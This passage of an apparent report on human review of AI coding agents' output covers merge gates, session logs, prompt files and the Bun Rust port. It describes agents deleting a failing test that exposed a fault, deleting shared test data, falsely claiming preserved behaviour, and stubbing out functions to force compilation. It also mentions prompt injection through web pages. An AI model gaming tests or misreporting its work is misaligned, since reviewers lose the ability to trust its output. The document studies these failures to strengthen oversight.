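GitHub's 2026 pages on reviewing Copilot's work no longer contain that passage. Its page on risks excludes only the user who asked Copilot to create the pull request, which suggests that Sam's approval counts. The September wording about "your approval" addresses a person whose review Copilot has requested, which also describes Sam after his comment. A team can settle the question in a test repository by having a second person instruct the agent and approve the result, then checking whether GitHub allows the merge.

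Sam's approval could reasonably count, because reviewers have always suggested improvements and then approved them, and two people took part in this example. If Priya reads Sam's 12 lines and Sam reads the rest, someone who didn't ask for it has checked each line. But GitHub does not require Priya to read anything after Sam's comment, so Sam may be the only person who checks those 12 lines.

How much this matters depends on what he asked for. A request to correct a misspelled label leaves little to judge, while a request to drop old orders changes what the feature does. A third person should approve the final version of changes like the second. If nobody else is available, Priya should at least record her approval of Sam's part.

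Sam can also avoid the problem by describing the fault and leaving the fix to Priya. This became easier in August 2025, when GitHub's *Copilot coding agent* (2025) announced that the agent would respond only when someone with write permission mentions @copilot. Before then, Copilot could treat a reviewer's ordinary remark on its pull request as an instruction and start work. Sam can now write "this will time out for large customers" without prompting Copilot to change the code. But if he writes out a complete solution and Priya pastes it into a comment for Copilot, the commit will name her even though he designed the change.

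The same difficulty now arises on pull requests that people write by hand. Copilot used to open a separate pull request when someone asked it to change an existing one. Since March 2026, it has pushed to the existing one by default, according to GitHub's *Ask @copilot to make changes to a pull request* (2026). A reviewer can still ask for a separate pull request, which keeps his contribution apart and lets the author approve it. But that pull request targets the author's branch, so a gate that protects only the main branch does not require anyone to review it before it merges into the author's branch.

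### GitLab treats the requester as the author

GitLab, a competing platform, has no special approval rule for agents. When a person starts one of its agents and the agent opens a merge request (GitLab's term for a pull request), GitLab records the person as the author. By default, GitLab doesn't let authors approve their own merge requests, so that person can't approve the agent's work.

GitLab's *Composite identity* argues that, for compliance purposes, prompting an AI system to write code amounts to writing it. It refers to several sets of rules that typically forbid one person from both writing and approving a change, including SOC 2, an auditing framework for service companies, and the Sarbanes-Oxley Act, a US law on financial reporting. Its reasoning also supports treating the requester as the author under PCI DSS, which it does not mention. However, GitLab sells AI agents, and an assessor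 does not have to accept its view.

GitLab can also deal with Sam's case. Git stores an author and a committer for each commit, who can differ. GitLab's *Composite Identity*, a guide for its developers, says that when an agent pushes its work directly with Git, the agent's account should be the author and the human who started the agent should be the committer. A team can turn on a setting that bars committers from approving. If Sam then starts an agent that adds commits to Priya's merge request in this way, he becomes a committer and can no longer approve it.

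The setting is off by default and does not cover every way of committing code. When an agent commits through GitLab's API, GitLab may list itself as the committer when it signs the commit. The check then uses the author instead, which can be the agent's account, so the person who started the agent may still be able to approve its changes.

GitHub is stricter than GitLab about scheduled work. It attributes an automation's pull requests to the person who created the automation, and that person cannot approve them. When a GitLab agent runs on a schedule, the agent's account is both author and committer, so a bar on approval by authors or committers does not apply to the employee who set up the schedule and wrote the agent's instructions.

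### Agents that work under a person's name

These rules work only if the platform has a record of who asked for the change. When an agent on Priya's own computer commits under her name, GitHub may have no data that distinguishes the agent's code from code she typed.

If Priya opens the pull request herself, she still cannot approve it, because GitHub bars people from approving pull requests they create. But Sam, the reviewer, is worse off, because the commits may not mention an agent or link to a session log, and Sam may assume that Priya wrote every line and can explain it.

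The self-approval rule can fail when somebody else opens the pull request. Suppose Priya's agent writes the code, she sends the branch to a colleague, and he opens the pull request. GitHub then has no record that she requested the work, so her approval can count. The rule on the latest push would prevent this only if she was the last to push.

Agents that use a bot account can cause a similar problem. In *GitLab broken CI on Cursor created merge request*, a thread on the forum of the AI code editor Cursor, a user complains that automated tests fail on merge requests from Cursor's cloud agent. A reply explains that Cursor gives its bot an access token limited to one GitLab project, so the bot can't reach some shared test files. The thread is about the failing tests, but if GitLab lists only the bot as author and committer, it may also let the person who instructed the bot approve the work.

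Asking developers to label agent-written code would be a weak remedy, given how many Linux contributors left the label out. Applying the same gate to every change is safer, because the number of approvals then does not depend on whether developers disclose using an agent. The team still needs to know who requested the work, so it could make the requester's name a required field in the pull request and treat a false entry as a breach of policy.

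### One-person projects and administrators

A project with a single maintainer has nobody else to approve changes. If the maintainer requires one approval and gives Copilot a task, her own approval does not count and the change cannot be merged. She can set the required number to zero, put herself on the bypass list or give another person write permission. The last option provides an independent reviewer, but it also lets someone she may barely know change her code. Turning on approvals by the AI reviewer would meet the requirement without another person reviewing the change.

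To be honest with users, a project with only one maintainer should say that she reviews her own agent's work, so they can decide whether that is good enough for their purpose. A small project may also lack the tools for a merge gate, because rulesets for private repositories require a paid GitHub plan.

Larger organisations have a different weak point, which is that administrators can edit or delete a repository's rules. An administrator can remove the approval rule for one merge and then restore it without using the bypass list, so the merge appears to meet the condition that nobody used a bypass. That condition is only meaningful if temporarily removing the rule also counts as a bypass.

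A company can reduce this risk by setting minimum rules for all its repositories at the enterprise level. GitHub says that the rulesets of individual organisations add to these rules and never override them, so a repository's administrator cannot remove an approval rule set for the whole enterprise. The enterprise's owners still can, so GitHub recommends copying audit logs to a separate security-monitoring system and setting alerts for attempts to bypass rules. If administrators cannot edit the copy, an investigator can use it to check whether somebody relaxed the rules just before a merge.

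### Running workflows before anyone has looked

The merge gate protects the main branch, but an agent's code can run before it is merged. GitHub Actions runs automated jobs, called workflows, that test, build or publish software. By default, no workflow runs on Copilot's changes until somebody with write permission clicks "Approve and run workflows".

In March 2026, GitHub gave repository administrators the option to remove that step. GitHub's *Optionally skip approval for Copilot coding agent Actions workflows* explains that waiting for a person delays finding out whether the agent's code passes its tests. It says approval is still the default because workflows may have access to tokens, secrets and repository permissions. GitHub treats Copilot like an outside contributor to an open-source project, whose code should not run with such access until someone has looked at it.

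With the option on, Copilot could alter a test script and GitHub would run it immediately. If the workflow holds a password for the customer database, code that nobody has read could use that password. Sam might find the problem an hour later and refuse to approve the change, but the script would already have run. GitHub tells reviewers to look out for changes to the workflow files themselves before clicking the button.

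The click is poor evidence of a review. Anyone with write permission can click, and GitHub does not say that this excludes the requester, so Priya could start the tests on her own agent's work without reading any of the code. Requiring the click still gives a person the chance to stop the code from running, and it prevents chain reactions in which a pull request from one automation triggers another.

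A team whose workflows only run tests and hold no secrets loses little by turning the step off, and its reviewers get test results sooner. If workflows can publish software or access customer data, the team should keep the default or move those jobs where unmerged code cannot reach them before turning the step off.

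## Session logs and prompt files as review evidence

In the refund example, the colleague who didn't notice that the manager check was missing had never seen the developer's instructions, which were in the session log. PCI DSS and SLSA do not require reviewers to open the session log, and GitHub's merge gate does not check whether they have, so each team has to decide how much of the log to include in a review.

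### GitHub's link from the commit to the log

In March 2026, GitHub began putting a link to the session log in the message of every commit its cloud agent makes, on a line labelled "Agent-Logs-Url". According to GitHub's *Trace any Copilot coding agent commit to its session logs*, reviewers can use the link to find out why Copilot made a change, and auditors can do the same later. The commit also names the requester as co-author, so an investigator who starts from one faulty line can find both who requested the change and the record of the agent's work.

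The link is most useful to people who had no part in the session. GitHub lists a session only for people who started it or prompted Copilot during it. Sam had done neither when he first reviewed Priya's export feature, so her session would not appear in his list, but he could open it from the commit. An outside auditor without access to the repository would need a copy of the log.

In April, GitHub added signatures to the agent's commits. A "Verified" label now shows that the agent made the commit and that nobody has tampered with it, according to GitHub's *Copilot cloud agent signs its commits*. Git signs the message along with the code, so nobody can change the link in the message to point to a harmless session without invalidating the signature. But the signature does not cover the session log itself, which is stored outside the commit. And if a team squashes the pull request, the new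 commit does not carry the agent's signature, and the link is lost unless the new message includes it.

The log contains what GitHub calls Copilot's "internal monologue" and the tools it used to explore the code, make changes and test them. GitHub has also added the output of the team's own setup steps and the work of subagents, which are helper agents that Copilot starts for jobs such as researching the existing code. The viewer hides the details of a subagent's work until the reader expands them, so a reviewer who only scrolls through the log could miss part of what happened.

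GitHub calls the link permanent, but neither its announcement nor its help page on tracking sessions specifies how long GitHub keeps the log. A dispute about a refund may come up a year after the merge. To protect itself, the shop can save a copy of the log using GitHub's command-line tool, though the feature that prints session logs is still in preview. The shop can then add the saved file's hash to the approval record.

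### What the diff leaves out

Suppose the developer at the shop had given the refund task to the cloud agent and her colleague opened the log from the commit. The entries below are invented.

| Session log | Diff | What the colleague should check |
|---|---|---|
| The task includes "only managers may refund more than 200 euros" | A manager check on the refund page, none on the form for refunding several orders at once | Whether the second form needs the check |
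| The agent read a forum answer about rounding and followed it | A new rounding function | Whether the advice is right for part refunds in euros |
| The agent wrote a test in which a junior employee refunds 250 euros, saw it fail and deleted it | Nothing | Why the test failed |
| The agent ran a script that deleted old orders from the shared test database | Nothing | Whether anyone needs those orders back |

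The task gives the colleague a rule to check against every path through the code.

The deleted test doesn't appear in the diff because the diff compares the agent's final version with the main branch, and the test was never in either. The colleague would see only passing tests unless he read the log, which would show that the agent had come across the fault and then deleted the test that revealed it.

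Outside text is also a security concern because a stranger can put instructions for coding agents in a web page or issue comment, and an agent might follow them. A reviewer can use the session log to compare what the agent read with what it did next.

If an agent can reach databases or other live systems, it can make changes that rejecting the pull request would not undo, such as deleting customer orders. The session log may be the only record of those changes, and it may be incomplete. When the agent runs a script, the log shows the command and whatever the script printed, which may not cover everything the script did.

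### Recorded actions and stated reasons

A session log mixes two kinds of evidence. The software that runs the agent records each command and its output, regardless of what the model writes about them. The model writes the plans, explanations and claims of success, which can be wrong.

*Diffs Are Cheap, Show Me the Trajectory* (Luo, Gao and colleagues, 2026) gives an example from cattrs, a Python library that converts plain data into typed objects. Developers can register their own conversion function, called a hook, for a type. The researchers had OpenAI's Codex add a mode that keeps the valid fields when others fail to convert. In the log, the agent wrote that its new code would rely on the registered hooks, which "preserves custom hook behavior". An AI reviewer with access to the log tested that claim by registering a hook that always returns 999 and running both modes on the value 1.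 The existing mode correctly returned 999, but the new mode ignored the hook and returned 1.

The agent's sentence was false, but it was useful because it gave the reviewer a specific claim to test. A reviewer who believed it without testing it would have missed the fault.

Recorded actions can also give reviewers leads. In another of the study's tasks, an agent added settings to FastAPI, a tool for building web services in Python. The log showed a failed test about which of two settings takes priority, then a repair, then 11 passing tests. A reviewer that knew this history tried a more deeply nested arrangement and found a related fault, in which the code treated a setting left unset as if someone had switched it off.

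Some stated reasons are harder to test. An agent may write that it deleted a test because the test was out of date. If the log shows that the test failed three times just before the deletion, the reviewer should give that sequence more weight than the explanation. The text GitHub calls the agent's "internal monologue" is more model output, not a direct view of the agent's thinking, and it may not match what led to the action. An auditor can use it to find questions but should look for the answers in the commands, test results and code.

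### Storing sessions with the code

For agents that run on developers' own computers, several companies have proposed ways to keep the sessions with the code.

Cursor's *Agent Trace* (2026) is a draft specification for recording which lines of a file came from a person, an AI system or both. Cognition's *Agent Trace* (2026) lists Cloudflare, Vercel and Google's agent Jules among the specification's supporters. In April, the software consultancy Thoughtworks rated the specification "Assess", its label for technology worth exploring, and noted early interest from teams (Thoughtworks' *Agent Trace*, 2026).

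An Agent Trace record can link each range of lines to the conversation that produced it, but the link is optional, so a team could follow the specification and still have no log to show a reviewer. The smallest valid record in the specification shows only that an AI system wrote lines 1 to 50 of a file. The draft has no standard field for the requester's name, and it leaves open where to store the records and what happens to them when a team merges or rearranges commits.

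Git AI, an open-source Git extension now part of OpenAI, records which lines changed each time an agent edits a file or runs a shell command. When the developer commits, it writes a Git note, which is text attached to a commit but not part of it. The note contains the agent, the model, the human author and the address of the full session. If the team squashes its commits, Git AI copies this information to the new commit, which solves a problem with GitHub's link. But people can change a note without changing the commit's hash, so the hash can't be used to detect tampering with the note.

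Thomas Dohmke, a former chief executive of GitHub, launched Entire in February 2026 with $60 million from investors (Dohmke, 2026, *Hello Entire World*). According to Scarlett (2026) on the company's site, its tool saves the agent's transcript, the developer's prompts and a record of who wrote each line, and links to them from the commit message. The tool originally stored the sessions on a separate branch of the same repository (Entire, 2026). TechStackups tried it with Claude Code, Anthropic's coding agent, and found that it captured the reasoning well.

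| System | Link between code and session | Where the session is | Weakness as evidence |
|---|---|---|---|
| Copilot cloud agent | Line in a signed commit message | GitHub | No stated period for keeping the log |
| Agent Trace | Separate record of line ranges | Up to each tool | The link to the conversation is optional |
| Git AI | Git note | The developer's computer, Git AI's cloud or the team's own store | Notes can change without changing the commit |
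| Entire | Line in the commit message | A separate branch or another repository | Developers can switch off the upload |

Claude Code and Codex each produce their own detailed records. Birkholz and Heldt (2026), in *draft-birkholz-verifiable-agent-conversations*, propose a common format with four kinds of entry: messages, tool use, reasoning and events. They based it on 1,452 sessions from five agents, including these two. Because the format separates tool use from reasoning, an auditor could extract the recorded actions from Claude Code or Codex sessions without reading the explanations.

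Logs can also contain passwords, customer records and remarks that developers never meant to publish. If sessions are stored on a branch of the main repository, everyone who can read the code can read them, which in a public project means anyone. Entire lets teams send sessions to a separate repository instead. Git AI has kept them outside Git since version 1.0.0, partly so that teams can control access and keep personal data and secrets out of the code's history.

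Luo and colleagues recommend scanning logs for secrets before anyone shares them, and applying the same access limits to summaries made from them. The shop should compute the hash for its approval record after removing any secrets, because removing a password later would change the file's hash and make it look tampered with. If a customer later has the right to have data deleted, the shop can remove a log kept in a separate store without changing the code's history, and should record why it was removed.

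Storage may also move from one company to another. NDTV Profit's *Taking On Microsoft’s GitHub?* reports that OpenAI is buying Pierre Computer, whose code storage Codex already uses, and that Cursor and Dohmke have each announced a rival to GitHub. If a team changes platforms and leaves its logs behind, the links to them in its commits may stop working.

### What reviewers say they rely on

In *Plausible Is Not Enough*, Rahman, Alam and colleagues (2026) surveyed 239 software practitioners from 31 countries. They recruited participants through LinkedIn and through open-source projects, some of which already received pull requests from agents. More than three quarters of the participants had reviewed at least ten AI-written pull requests. Each answered matching questions about human-written and AI-written changes, so the researchers could compare each person's answers.

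Respondents were asked what most often convinces them that they have checked a change enough to approve it. For AI-written changes, 55.2% chose their own reasoning through the critical cases, compared with 28.5% for human-written ones. Fewer chose tests of the risky behaviour for AI-written changes (23.8%) than for human-written ones (41.0%). Only 8.8% chose an explanation from the requester or the pull request description. If they were unsure about one part of a change and had no time to verify it, 43.9% would block an AI-written change, compared with 19.4% for a human-written one.

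More reviewers run or inspect tests when checking difficult logic in AI-written code than in human-written code (65.0% against 52.1%), but they are less willing to approve an AI-written change because the tests pass. One respondent wrote, "I don't trust LLM-generated evidence, only code." Such a reviewer would have little use for an agent's explanations but might accept a recorded test failure.

Survey respondents also chose which material would make a review more efficient. For AI-written changes, the most popular choice was a clear statement of intent and constraints (47.7%). The next most popular were a minimal reproduction of the problem or tests written first (37.7%), a summary of which parts the AI system had generated (35.6%), and a statement from a person that they could explain and maintain the change (33.9%). The reported options did not include prompts or session logs, so the results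 don't show whether reviewers want them. The demand for a statement of intent and constraints supports giving reviewers the original task, which often contains both.

These answers describe what people believe they do. The question about human-written code also always came first, which may have led them to exaggerate the difference. Rahman and colleagues call for controlled experiments on which evidence improves reviewers' decisions.

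### Experiments with and without the log

Nobody appears to have published an experiment that compares human reviewers with and without prompts or session logs. The closest experiments that Rahman and colleagues describe tested whether people treat code differently when they know an AI system wrote it. In one, with 28 participants, knowing this led to more checking. Another, with 385 developers, varied the complexity of the code and whether a label named its author as human or AI. The label had no clear effect on whether the developers accepted a change.

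In an experiment with AI reviewers, Luo and colleagues had each of three combinations of model and tool attempt 113 programming tasks, which produced 339 changes with complete logs. To list what a good review should find, they had a model compare each change with a reference solution that the agents had never seen and write review comments about the problems it found, 882 in total. A similar method, tested on 100 pull requests that people had reviewed, recovered about 81% of the human reviewers' comments.

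AI reviewers then examined each change. All had the diff and the repository, and some also had a version of the log.

| What the reviewer used besides the code | Share of all comments found | Share found for faults that made the task fail |
|---|---|---|
| Nothing | 23.0% | 22.9% |
| The full log | 25.9% | Not reported |
| The full log, after examining the code first | 27.1% | 32.5% |
| Evidence it had selected from the log | 27.8% | 31.7% |
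| The task and the agent's messages, without commands or output | 29.0% | 30.8% |
| A list of questions, each linked to entries in the log | 30.4% | 40.4% |

The full log helped only a little, and reviewers did slightly worse with it in two of the six combinations of coding agent and review tool. The reviewers retrieved only about 10% of the log's text. The list of questions helped most, particularly with serious faults, although only 51 of the 882 comments concerned such faults. Using the list also cost roughly three to four times as much per review as using the diff alone.

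In this comparison, reviewers without the log also lacked a description of the task, which the log includes. Some of the gain, perhaps much of it, may therefore come from knowing what the agent was supposed to do. The researchers also did not count false alarms, so the reviewers that found more faults may have raised more mistaken objections too.

An experiment on design documents suggests how much the original instructions matter. In *The Elephant-Goldfish Model for software design review*, Farrag (2026) planted nine faults in each of 47 documents and wrote a matching conversation between a developer and an AI system. Some faults were decisions from the conversation that the document left out, like the missing manager check. AI reviewers that read the conversation found 94.8% of these omissions, and those with only the document found 62.4%. When the document contradicted a requirement that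 appeared only in the conversation, reviewers found 98.3% of the contradictions with the conversation and 0.2% without it.

The second result mostly follows from the experiment's design, since Farrag had discarded any contradictions that reviewers could spot from the document alone. The first result is stronger evidence. Human review of code differs from AI review of design documents, but people also cannot check a requirement they do not know about. There is therefore a good case for showing reviewers the task and any later instructions, even without an experiment on people, but a weaker one for showing them the rest of the log.

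### Reading the diff before the log

A reviewer who reads the session log first may adopt the agent's assumptions and judge the change less independently. For example, a reviewer who has read in the log that every refund now requires a manager may look less carefully for refunds that don't. In the AI-assisted rewrite of Bun, a program for running JavaScript, the reviewers received only the diff.

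Farrag's results are somewhat reassuring. Reviewers with the conversation found 87.5% of the faults that were visible in the document itself, and those without it found 88.4%, a difference too small to matter. But the conversations recorded genuine decisions and contained no false claims about finished work, which are the main danger in an agent's log.

Luo and colleagues' results are less comforting. In one combination, reviewers with the list of questions found 58 comments that the diff-only reviewers missed, but missed 28 that the diff-only reviewers found. The log may have drawn their attention away from these, or they may have missed them by chance, because AI reviewers' results vary from one run to the next. *How Much Effort Does an AI Code Reviewer Need?* (2026), an experiment on faulty patches, leaves the effect of a note from the author to later studies.

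It is also unclear which reading order is better. Reviewers that examined the code first found fewer issues overall than those that worked from the agent's messages, but slightly more of the serious ones. Reviewers also had different amounts of the log under the two methods, so reading order may not explain the difference.

The safest reading order for a human reviewer is probably the task description, then the diff and tests, then the session log. The task description contains the requirements without the agent's opinion of its own work. A reviewer who posts questions before opening the log has already formed their own view of the code, and the dated comments are evidence that they examined it. This takes very little effort, so it is worth doing even though nobody has shown that it prevents mistakes.

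The reviewer does not have to read the whole log. He can search it for failed or deleted tests, text from outside sources, commands that reach beyond the repository, and later instructions from the requester. For a spelling correction, the task and the diff are enough. A tool could also list the important commands automatically, but if the agent compiles the list, the reviewer is again relying on the agent's account.

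### Prompt files need their own review

Unlike a session log, which covers one piece of work, a prompt file affects every later session that reads it. Suppose a developer at the shop adds a line to AGENTS.md: "Do not add permission checks to payment code, because the checkout service handles them." The checkout service does handle these checks for payments, but not for refunds. A reviewer might approve such a short note in seconds, and agents could then leave manager checks out of refund code for months, while the logs showed them following their instructions.

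GitLab requires a dedicated review for every change to its folder of AI instruction files, with approval from someone responsible for the company's agent setup. According to its guide, this is because a mistake immediately affects all contributors' sessions, with no gradual release. Reviewers should treat the files as prompts and look for vague wording, contradictions and anything an agent could misread. Attackers can also target prompt text. In 2025, someone planted a malicious prompt in Amazon's coding assistant Q.

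Reading a prompt change may not be enough, because it is hard to predict how a model will respond to a new instruction. GitLab uses one prompt to turn its documentation into short rules for agents, and considers changes to that prompt the riskiest in the folder. It advises reviewers to generate a sample of the rules on a separate branch and inspect them before merging. The shop could do the same by giving an agent two or three old refund tasks with the new AGENTS.md and comparing the code.

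The rules generated from GitLab's documentation also feed into the instructions for its AI reviewer. One bad rule could therefore lead an agent to write faulty code and the AI reviewer to accept it. A person has to compare the generated rules with the documentation before GitLab merges them.

However, its merge gate does not fully enforce the process. For the generated files, the platform may require approval only from the team that owns the documentation. In that case, the guide says to request the other approval separately, which someone has to remember to do.

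Investigators also need to know which instructions an agent had. If the prompt file is in the repository, the agent's starting commit identifies the version. But according to GitLab's guide, Claude Code skips AGENTS.md when it finds CLAUDE.md or CLAUDE.local.md. If a developer has a local file of that kind, the agent could miss the shop's approved instructions unless the local file tells it to read them. The session log should therefore list each instruction file the agent loaded, with its hash.

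On GitHub, the shop can use the rule that protects its refunds folder to require a named team's approval for any change to AGENTS.md. The rule should also cover CLAUDE.md and similar files, or a developer could add one and change the agents' instructions without that team's approval.

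## The Bun rewrite: a million lines reviewed mainly by AI

Bun, which runs JavaScript outside a web browser, has belonged to Anthropic since December 2025, and its command-line tool has more than 22 million downloads a month. In May 2026 Bun's creator, Jarred Sumner, used Claude to translate it from the programming language Zig to Rust. The work took 11 days and reached the main branch as a single pull request with 1,009,272 added lines, far more than one person could have read in that time.

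Sumner describes the project in *Rewriting Bun in Rust* (2026). He works for Anthropic, which sells the model he used, so he has an interest in its success, but he also reports what went wrong.

### How Claude ported the code

Sumner wanted to get rid of memory bugs. Bun kept crashing or leaking because its Zig code released memory too early, twice or never. Rust's compiler rejects many such mistakes. He estimates that porting Bun by hand would have taken three engineers about a year, with no time for other improvements.

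Sumner began with the instructions. After about three hours of discussion with him, Claude wrote PORTING.md, a guide to expressing Bun's Zig patterns in Rust. A second file, LIFETIMES.tsv, recorded how long the program needs to keep particular pieces of data. AI reviewers checked the two files against each other, and Sumner also read them.

After a trial on three of the 1,448 Zig files, Claude ported the rest. At the peak, about 64 Claude instances ran at once. One instance wrote each piece of code, at least two "adversarial reviewers" looked for reasons it would fail, and another instance applied their corrections. According to Sumner, two reviewers checked every line before Claude committed it.

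None of the code worked at first. Claude had to fix about 16,000 compiler errors and then the failing tests. When Sumner told it to get everything to compile, it replaced some of the faulty functions with empty stand-ins and wrote long comments defending its workarounds. He told the reviewers to reject any workaround that needed a paragraph of justification, and the problem stopped within a few hours. He generally handled problems this way, by correcting the instructions and letting Claude redo the code.

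The instruction guide is the easiest part of the project for an outsider to review. It was about 600 lines long, according to Gergely in *What can we learn from Bun's rapid Rust rewrite with AI*, and readers of the discussion site Hacker News found it while the port was under way. An expert could read it in an afternoon, and correcting a mistake in it might prevent the same fault in hundreds of files, but reading it does not show whether Claude followed it.

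### Who reviewed and approved the pull request

Sumner says he checked that the AI reviewers were catching differences between the Zig and Rust versions and enforcing the two guides. He also read "a lot of the code" with the two versions side by side. He wrote the first version of Bun, so he was well qualified to review the port. But he was not an independent reviewer, because he had requested the port and steered it throughout.

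The Bun rewrite may not have had an independent human reviewer. Liu's *My Thoughts on Bun's Rust Rewrite*, a post on a personal website, reports that two bots had approved the pull request and that the only human on the reviewer list had not yet responded. Sumner's account does not confirm this, but it mentions no other human reviewer and credits the port to "1 engineer". Liu's conclusion that Claude reviewed its own work is not quite right, because one of the bots he names belongs to CodeRabbit, a separate company. Neither bot would count towards SLSA level 4, which requires two trusted people.

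Sumner's account is less clear about what the AI reviewers could see. He writes that a reviewer received the diff "and nothing else", but in the trial run the reviewers also compared each Rust file with its Zig original and with the guides. He later checked that they were catching discrepancies between the two languages, which they could hardly have done from the Rust alone. Perhaps by "nothing else" he meant only that they never saw the implementer's reasoning.

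An auditor could use the approval record to establish who merged the code and when, but not which of the million lines a person had examined. Some commit messages in the public repository credit the AI review that led to a fix, but Sumner doesn't list the files he read, and he published his description of the review eight weeks after the merge.

If Liu is right, the merge went ahead while a requested human review was outstanding, so either no merge gate required that review or someone bypassed the gate. Sumner had set his own conditions for merging. He waited until every test passed on all platforms, checked that the tests were actually running, tried some commands on his own computer and then "pressed the merge button". Nine days earlier, according to heise's *AI Porting*, he had told critics there was a "very high chance" that he would throw all the code away, which gave any colleague who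 believed him little reason to start reading it.

### How long would a human review have taken?

The rate of 400 lines an hour for a careful reviewer is an assumption, so the table also shows a slower and a faster rate. The last column includes Bun's 535,496 lines of Zig, because a reviewer has to read both the original and the port to check whether they behave the same.

| Lines read per hour | Hours for the Rust code | Hours for the Rust and Zig code |
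|---|---|---|
| 200 | 5,046 | 7,724 |
| 400 | 2,523 | 3,862 |
| 1,000 | 1,009 | 1,545 |

At 400 lines an hour, one person reading 40 hours a week would need 63 weeks to read the Rust code. Few people can concentrate on code for that many hours a week, and at 20 hours a week the job would take nearly two and a half years. Liu writes that the pull request was open for six days. Reading all the code in that time would have required about 105 reviewers, each reading four hours a day.

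Much of a mechanical port is repetitive, so the faster rate may be realistic for some files. Even at that rate, one person would need 25 weeks of full-time work to read the Rust code alone.

Full review would also have used up much of the labour Claude saved. Writing the Rust code by hand would have taken three engineers a year, or about 5,400 hours at 1,800 hours each. Reading it would take almost half as long, and reading the original version as well would bring that to more than 70%. At its peak, Claude wrote about 1,300 lines a minute, and each minute's output would take a person more than three hours to read.

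### Splitting, sampling or refusing the change

Splitting the pull request would have let several people share the work and approve the parts they had read, though the total reading time would have been the same. Sumner divided the Rust code into about 100 packages, averaging about 10,000 lines, or 25 hours of reading, each. The team could have reviewed them one by one on a separate branch and merged everything at the end. Merging each package when it was ready would have been harder, because the tests could not run until most of the program existed. Sumner had also rejected a gradual port because it would have required temporary code to connect the two languages.

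Sampling reduces the work, but it gives weaker assurance than people might expect. If a share p of the files have a serious fault, the chance that a random sample of n files contains none of the faulty files is about (1 − p)ⁿ. With 100 files, that chance falls to 5% when p is about 3%. So a reviewer who reads 100 files, which takes roughly 174 hours, and finds nothing serious can be fairly confident that fewer than 3% of the 1,448 files, or about 43, have such a fault. The calculation assumes that the reviewer notices every fault in the files they read.

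A better plan would combine a random sample with a full reading of the riskiest code. Rust programmers use the keyword "unsafe" to mark code where the compiler can't make its usual memory checks. heise reports complaints that Claude had used the keyword too freely, which would weaken the main benefit of moving to Rust. In July the unsafe blocks contained about 27,000 lines, which one person could read in 68 hours, plus some time for the surrounding code.

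Together with the sample, that comes to about 242 hours, or four weeks for three people who each spend half their time on it. There was enough time for this between 14 May, when Sumner merged the port, and 17 June, when Anthropic first shipped it inside Claude Code. Sumner defends the quick merge on the grounds that merging is not releasing, and at first only people who chose Bun's experimental version received the new code. But that defence holds only if someone uses the time between merge and release to review the code.

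If the team had waited to merge the port, it would have had to make every bug fix twice in the meantime, once in Zig and once in Rust. Even so, nobody can honestly approve a million lines in six days as if they had read them. A project that promises independent human review of every change should therefore refuse to merge one like this until the review is complete, or tell its users that it made an exception.

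### The same model in a separate context

Sumner used separate reviewers because, as in human code review, an author who wants to merge a change may judge it too kindly. He gave each reviewer its own context window (the text a model works from) without the implementer's reasoning, and told it to assume the code was wrong.

These reviewers caught some subtle bugs. In one file, the new code asked an outside library to close a connection to another process and then immediately released the memory describing that connection. Because the library finishes closing connections a moment later, it would have used the released memory and then tried to release it again. The code compiled without errors, and AkitaOnRails' *The Bun in Rust Response Andrew Kelly Should Have Written* (2026), a defence of the rewrite whose author used AI models for the technical analysis, points out that the compiler could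 not have caught this bug and the review did.

*Cross-Context Review* (2026) also provides experimental support for separating writer and reviewer. A model reviewed its work better in a fresh session than it did by reviewing repeatedly in the session that had produced the work. A second review in the original session showed no clear improvement over the first.

However, a fresh session of the same model has the same gaps in its knowledge, so if Claude is wrong about how a Rust function behaves, a second Claude may be too. *When Does a Second Model Help* (2026) measured a 52.2% overlap between the findings of reviewers that used the same model. This suggests that a second Claude reviewer was worth having, since it would probably find things the first had not. But the figure only covers faults that reviewers found, and the faults that every reviewer missed matter more to Bun's users.

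A reviewer from a different company might not solve the problem either. The same paper cites an analysis of more than 350 models. On one set of tests, when two models both answered a question wrong, they gave the same wrong answer about 60% of the time. Larger and more accurate models had more errors in common.

Models may also favor code in their own style. In *Style, Not Self* (2026), Claude Haiku chose its own solution over one by the model DeepSeek 75.2% of the time, while Gemini and DeepSeek, judging the same pairs, chose Claude's about 64% of the time. The difference was no longer clear after the researchers made the code's style uniform. Sumner's instruction to look for faults may have offset such a preference, but nobody has tested this on Bun.

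Self-review may be more useful for some models than for others. *Cross-Model LLM Code Review* (2026) found opposite results when Codex and Claude reviewed their own drafts. Its explanation is that Codex left errors that a second pass could fix, while Claude at high effort had probably already caught most of what a reviewer could find by reading. If this also holds for ports, Claude's reviewers added the least where its first attempt was most careful.

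*How Much Effort Does an AI Code Reviewer Need?* gives an idea of how much a reviewer in a fresh context can miss. The researchers had Claude models review 90 patches (small code changes) to the web framework Django. All had passed the usual tests, but 55 failed stricter ones. The reviewers could read the whole repository and write their own tests, but saw none of the patch author's messages. Claude Opus 5.5 accepted 67% of the wrong patches at its low effort setting and 45% at high. No model accepted fewer than 45% at any setting.

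If two reviewers each miss 45% of wrong changes and their mistakes are unrelated, about 20% of wrong changes will get past both (0.45 × 0.45). If they always miss the same ones, the figure stays at 45%. Two instances of one model probably fall somewhere in between.

These percentages do not apply directly to Bun. Other agents wrote the patches, the reviewers were not told to assume a fault, and for 32 of the 55 wrong patches, the original request may not have required what the stricter test checked. The lead authors also work for a company that makes software for reviewing agents' code. But the result is a good reason not to treat an AI reviewer's approval as proof that a change is correct.

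### Nineteen known regressions

By July Sumner knew of 19 regressions, which are things that worked in the Zig version and broke in the Rust one. The team had fixed all of them. Most came from code that looks the same in both languages but behaves differently. He describes four in detail:

| What users saw | Cause | Could a reviewer have spotted it in the diff alone? |
|---|---|---|
| Live updating of web pages broke in some React projects | A necessary call stood inside a check that Rust removes from release builds and Zig keeps | Probably, with a good knowledge of Rust |
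| Bun crashed on certain text with an odd number of bytes | The Zig code ignored the last byte, but the Rust function stops the program | Only by thinking of odd lengths |
| Bun crashed on very large projects | Claude had used a temporary value of 64 where the Zig version had 2,048 | Yes, because a comment called the value a stand-in |
| A stray "r" appeared after package names | The Rust code looked for colour markers after inserting the name, not before | Probably not without the Zig version |

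The temporary value is the most troubling of the four. It cut the number of long filenames Bun could store from 8.4 million to 270,272, a limit that real projects reached. According to the comment beside it, a later phase of the port would supply the right number, so any reviewer checking for unfinished work could have found it. A person could have searched the whole port for phrases such as "stand-in" and "until Phase B" in a few minutes.

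Tests on a debug build would have missed the first regression. The removed call still worked in debug builds, which developers use to look for faults, and failed only in the release version that users receive.

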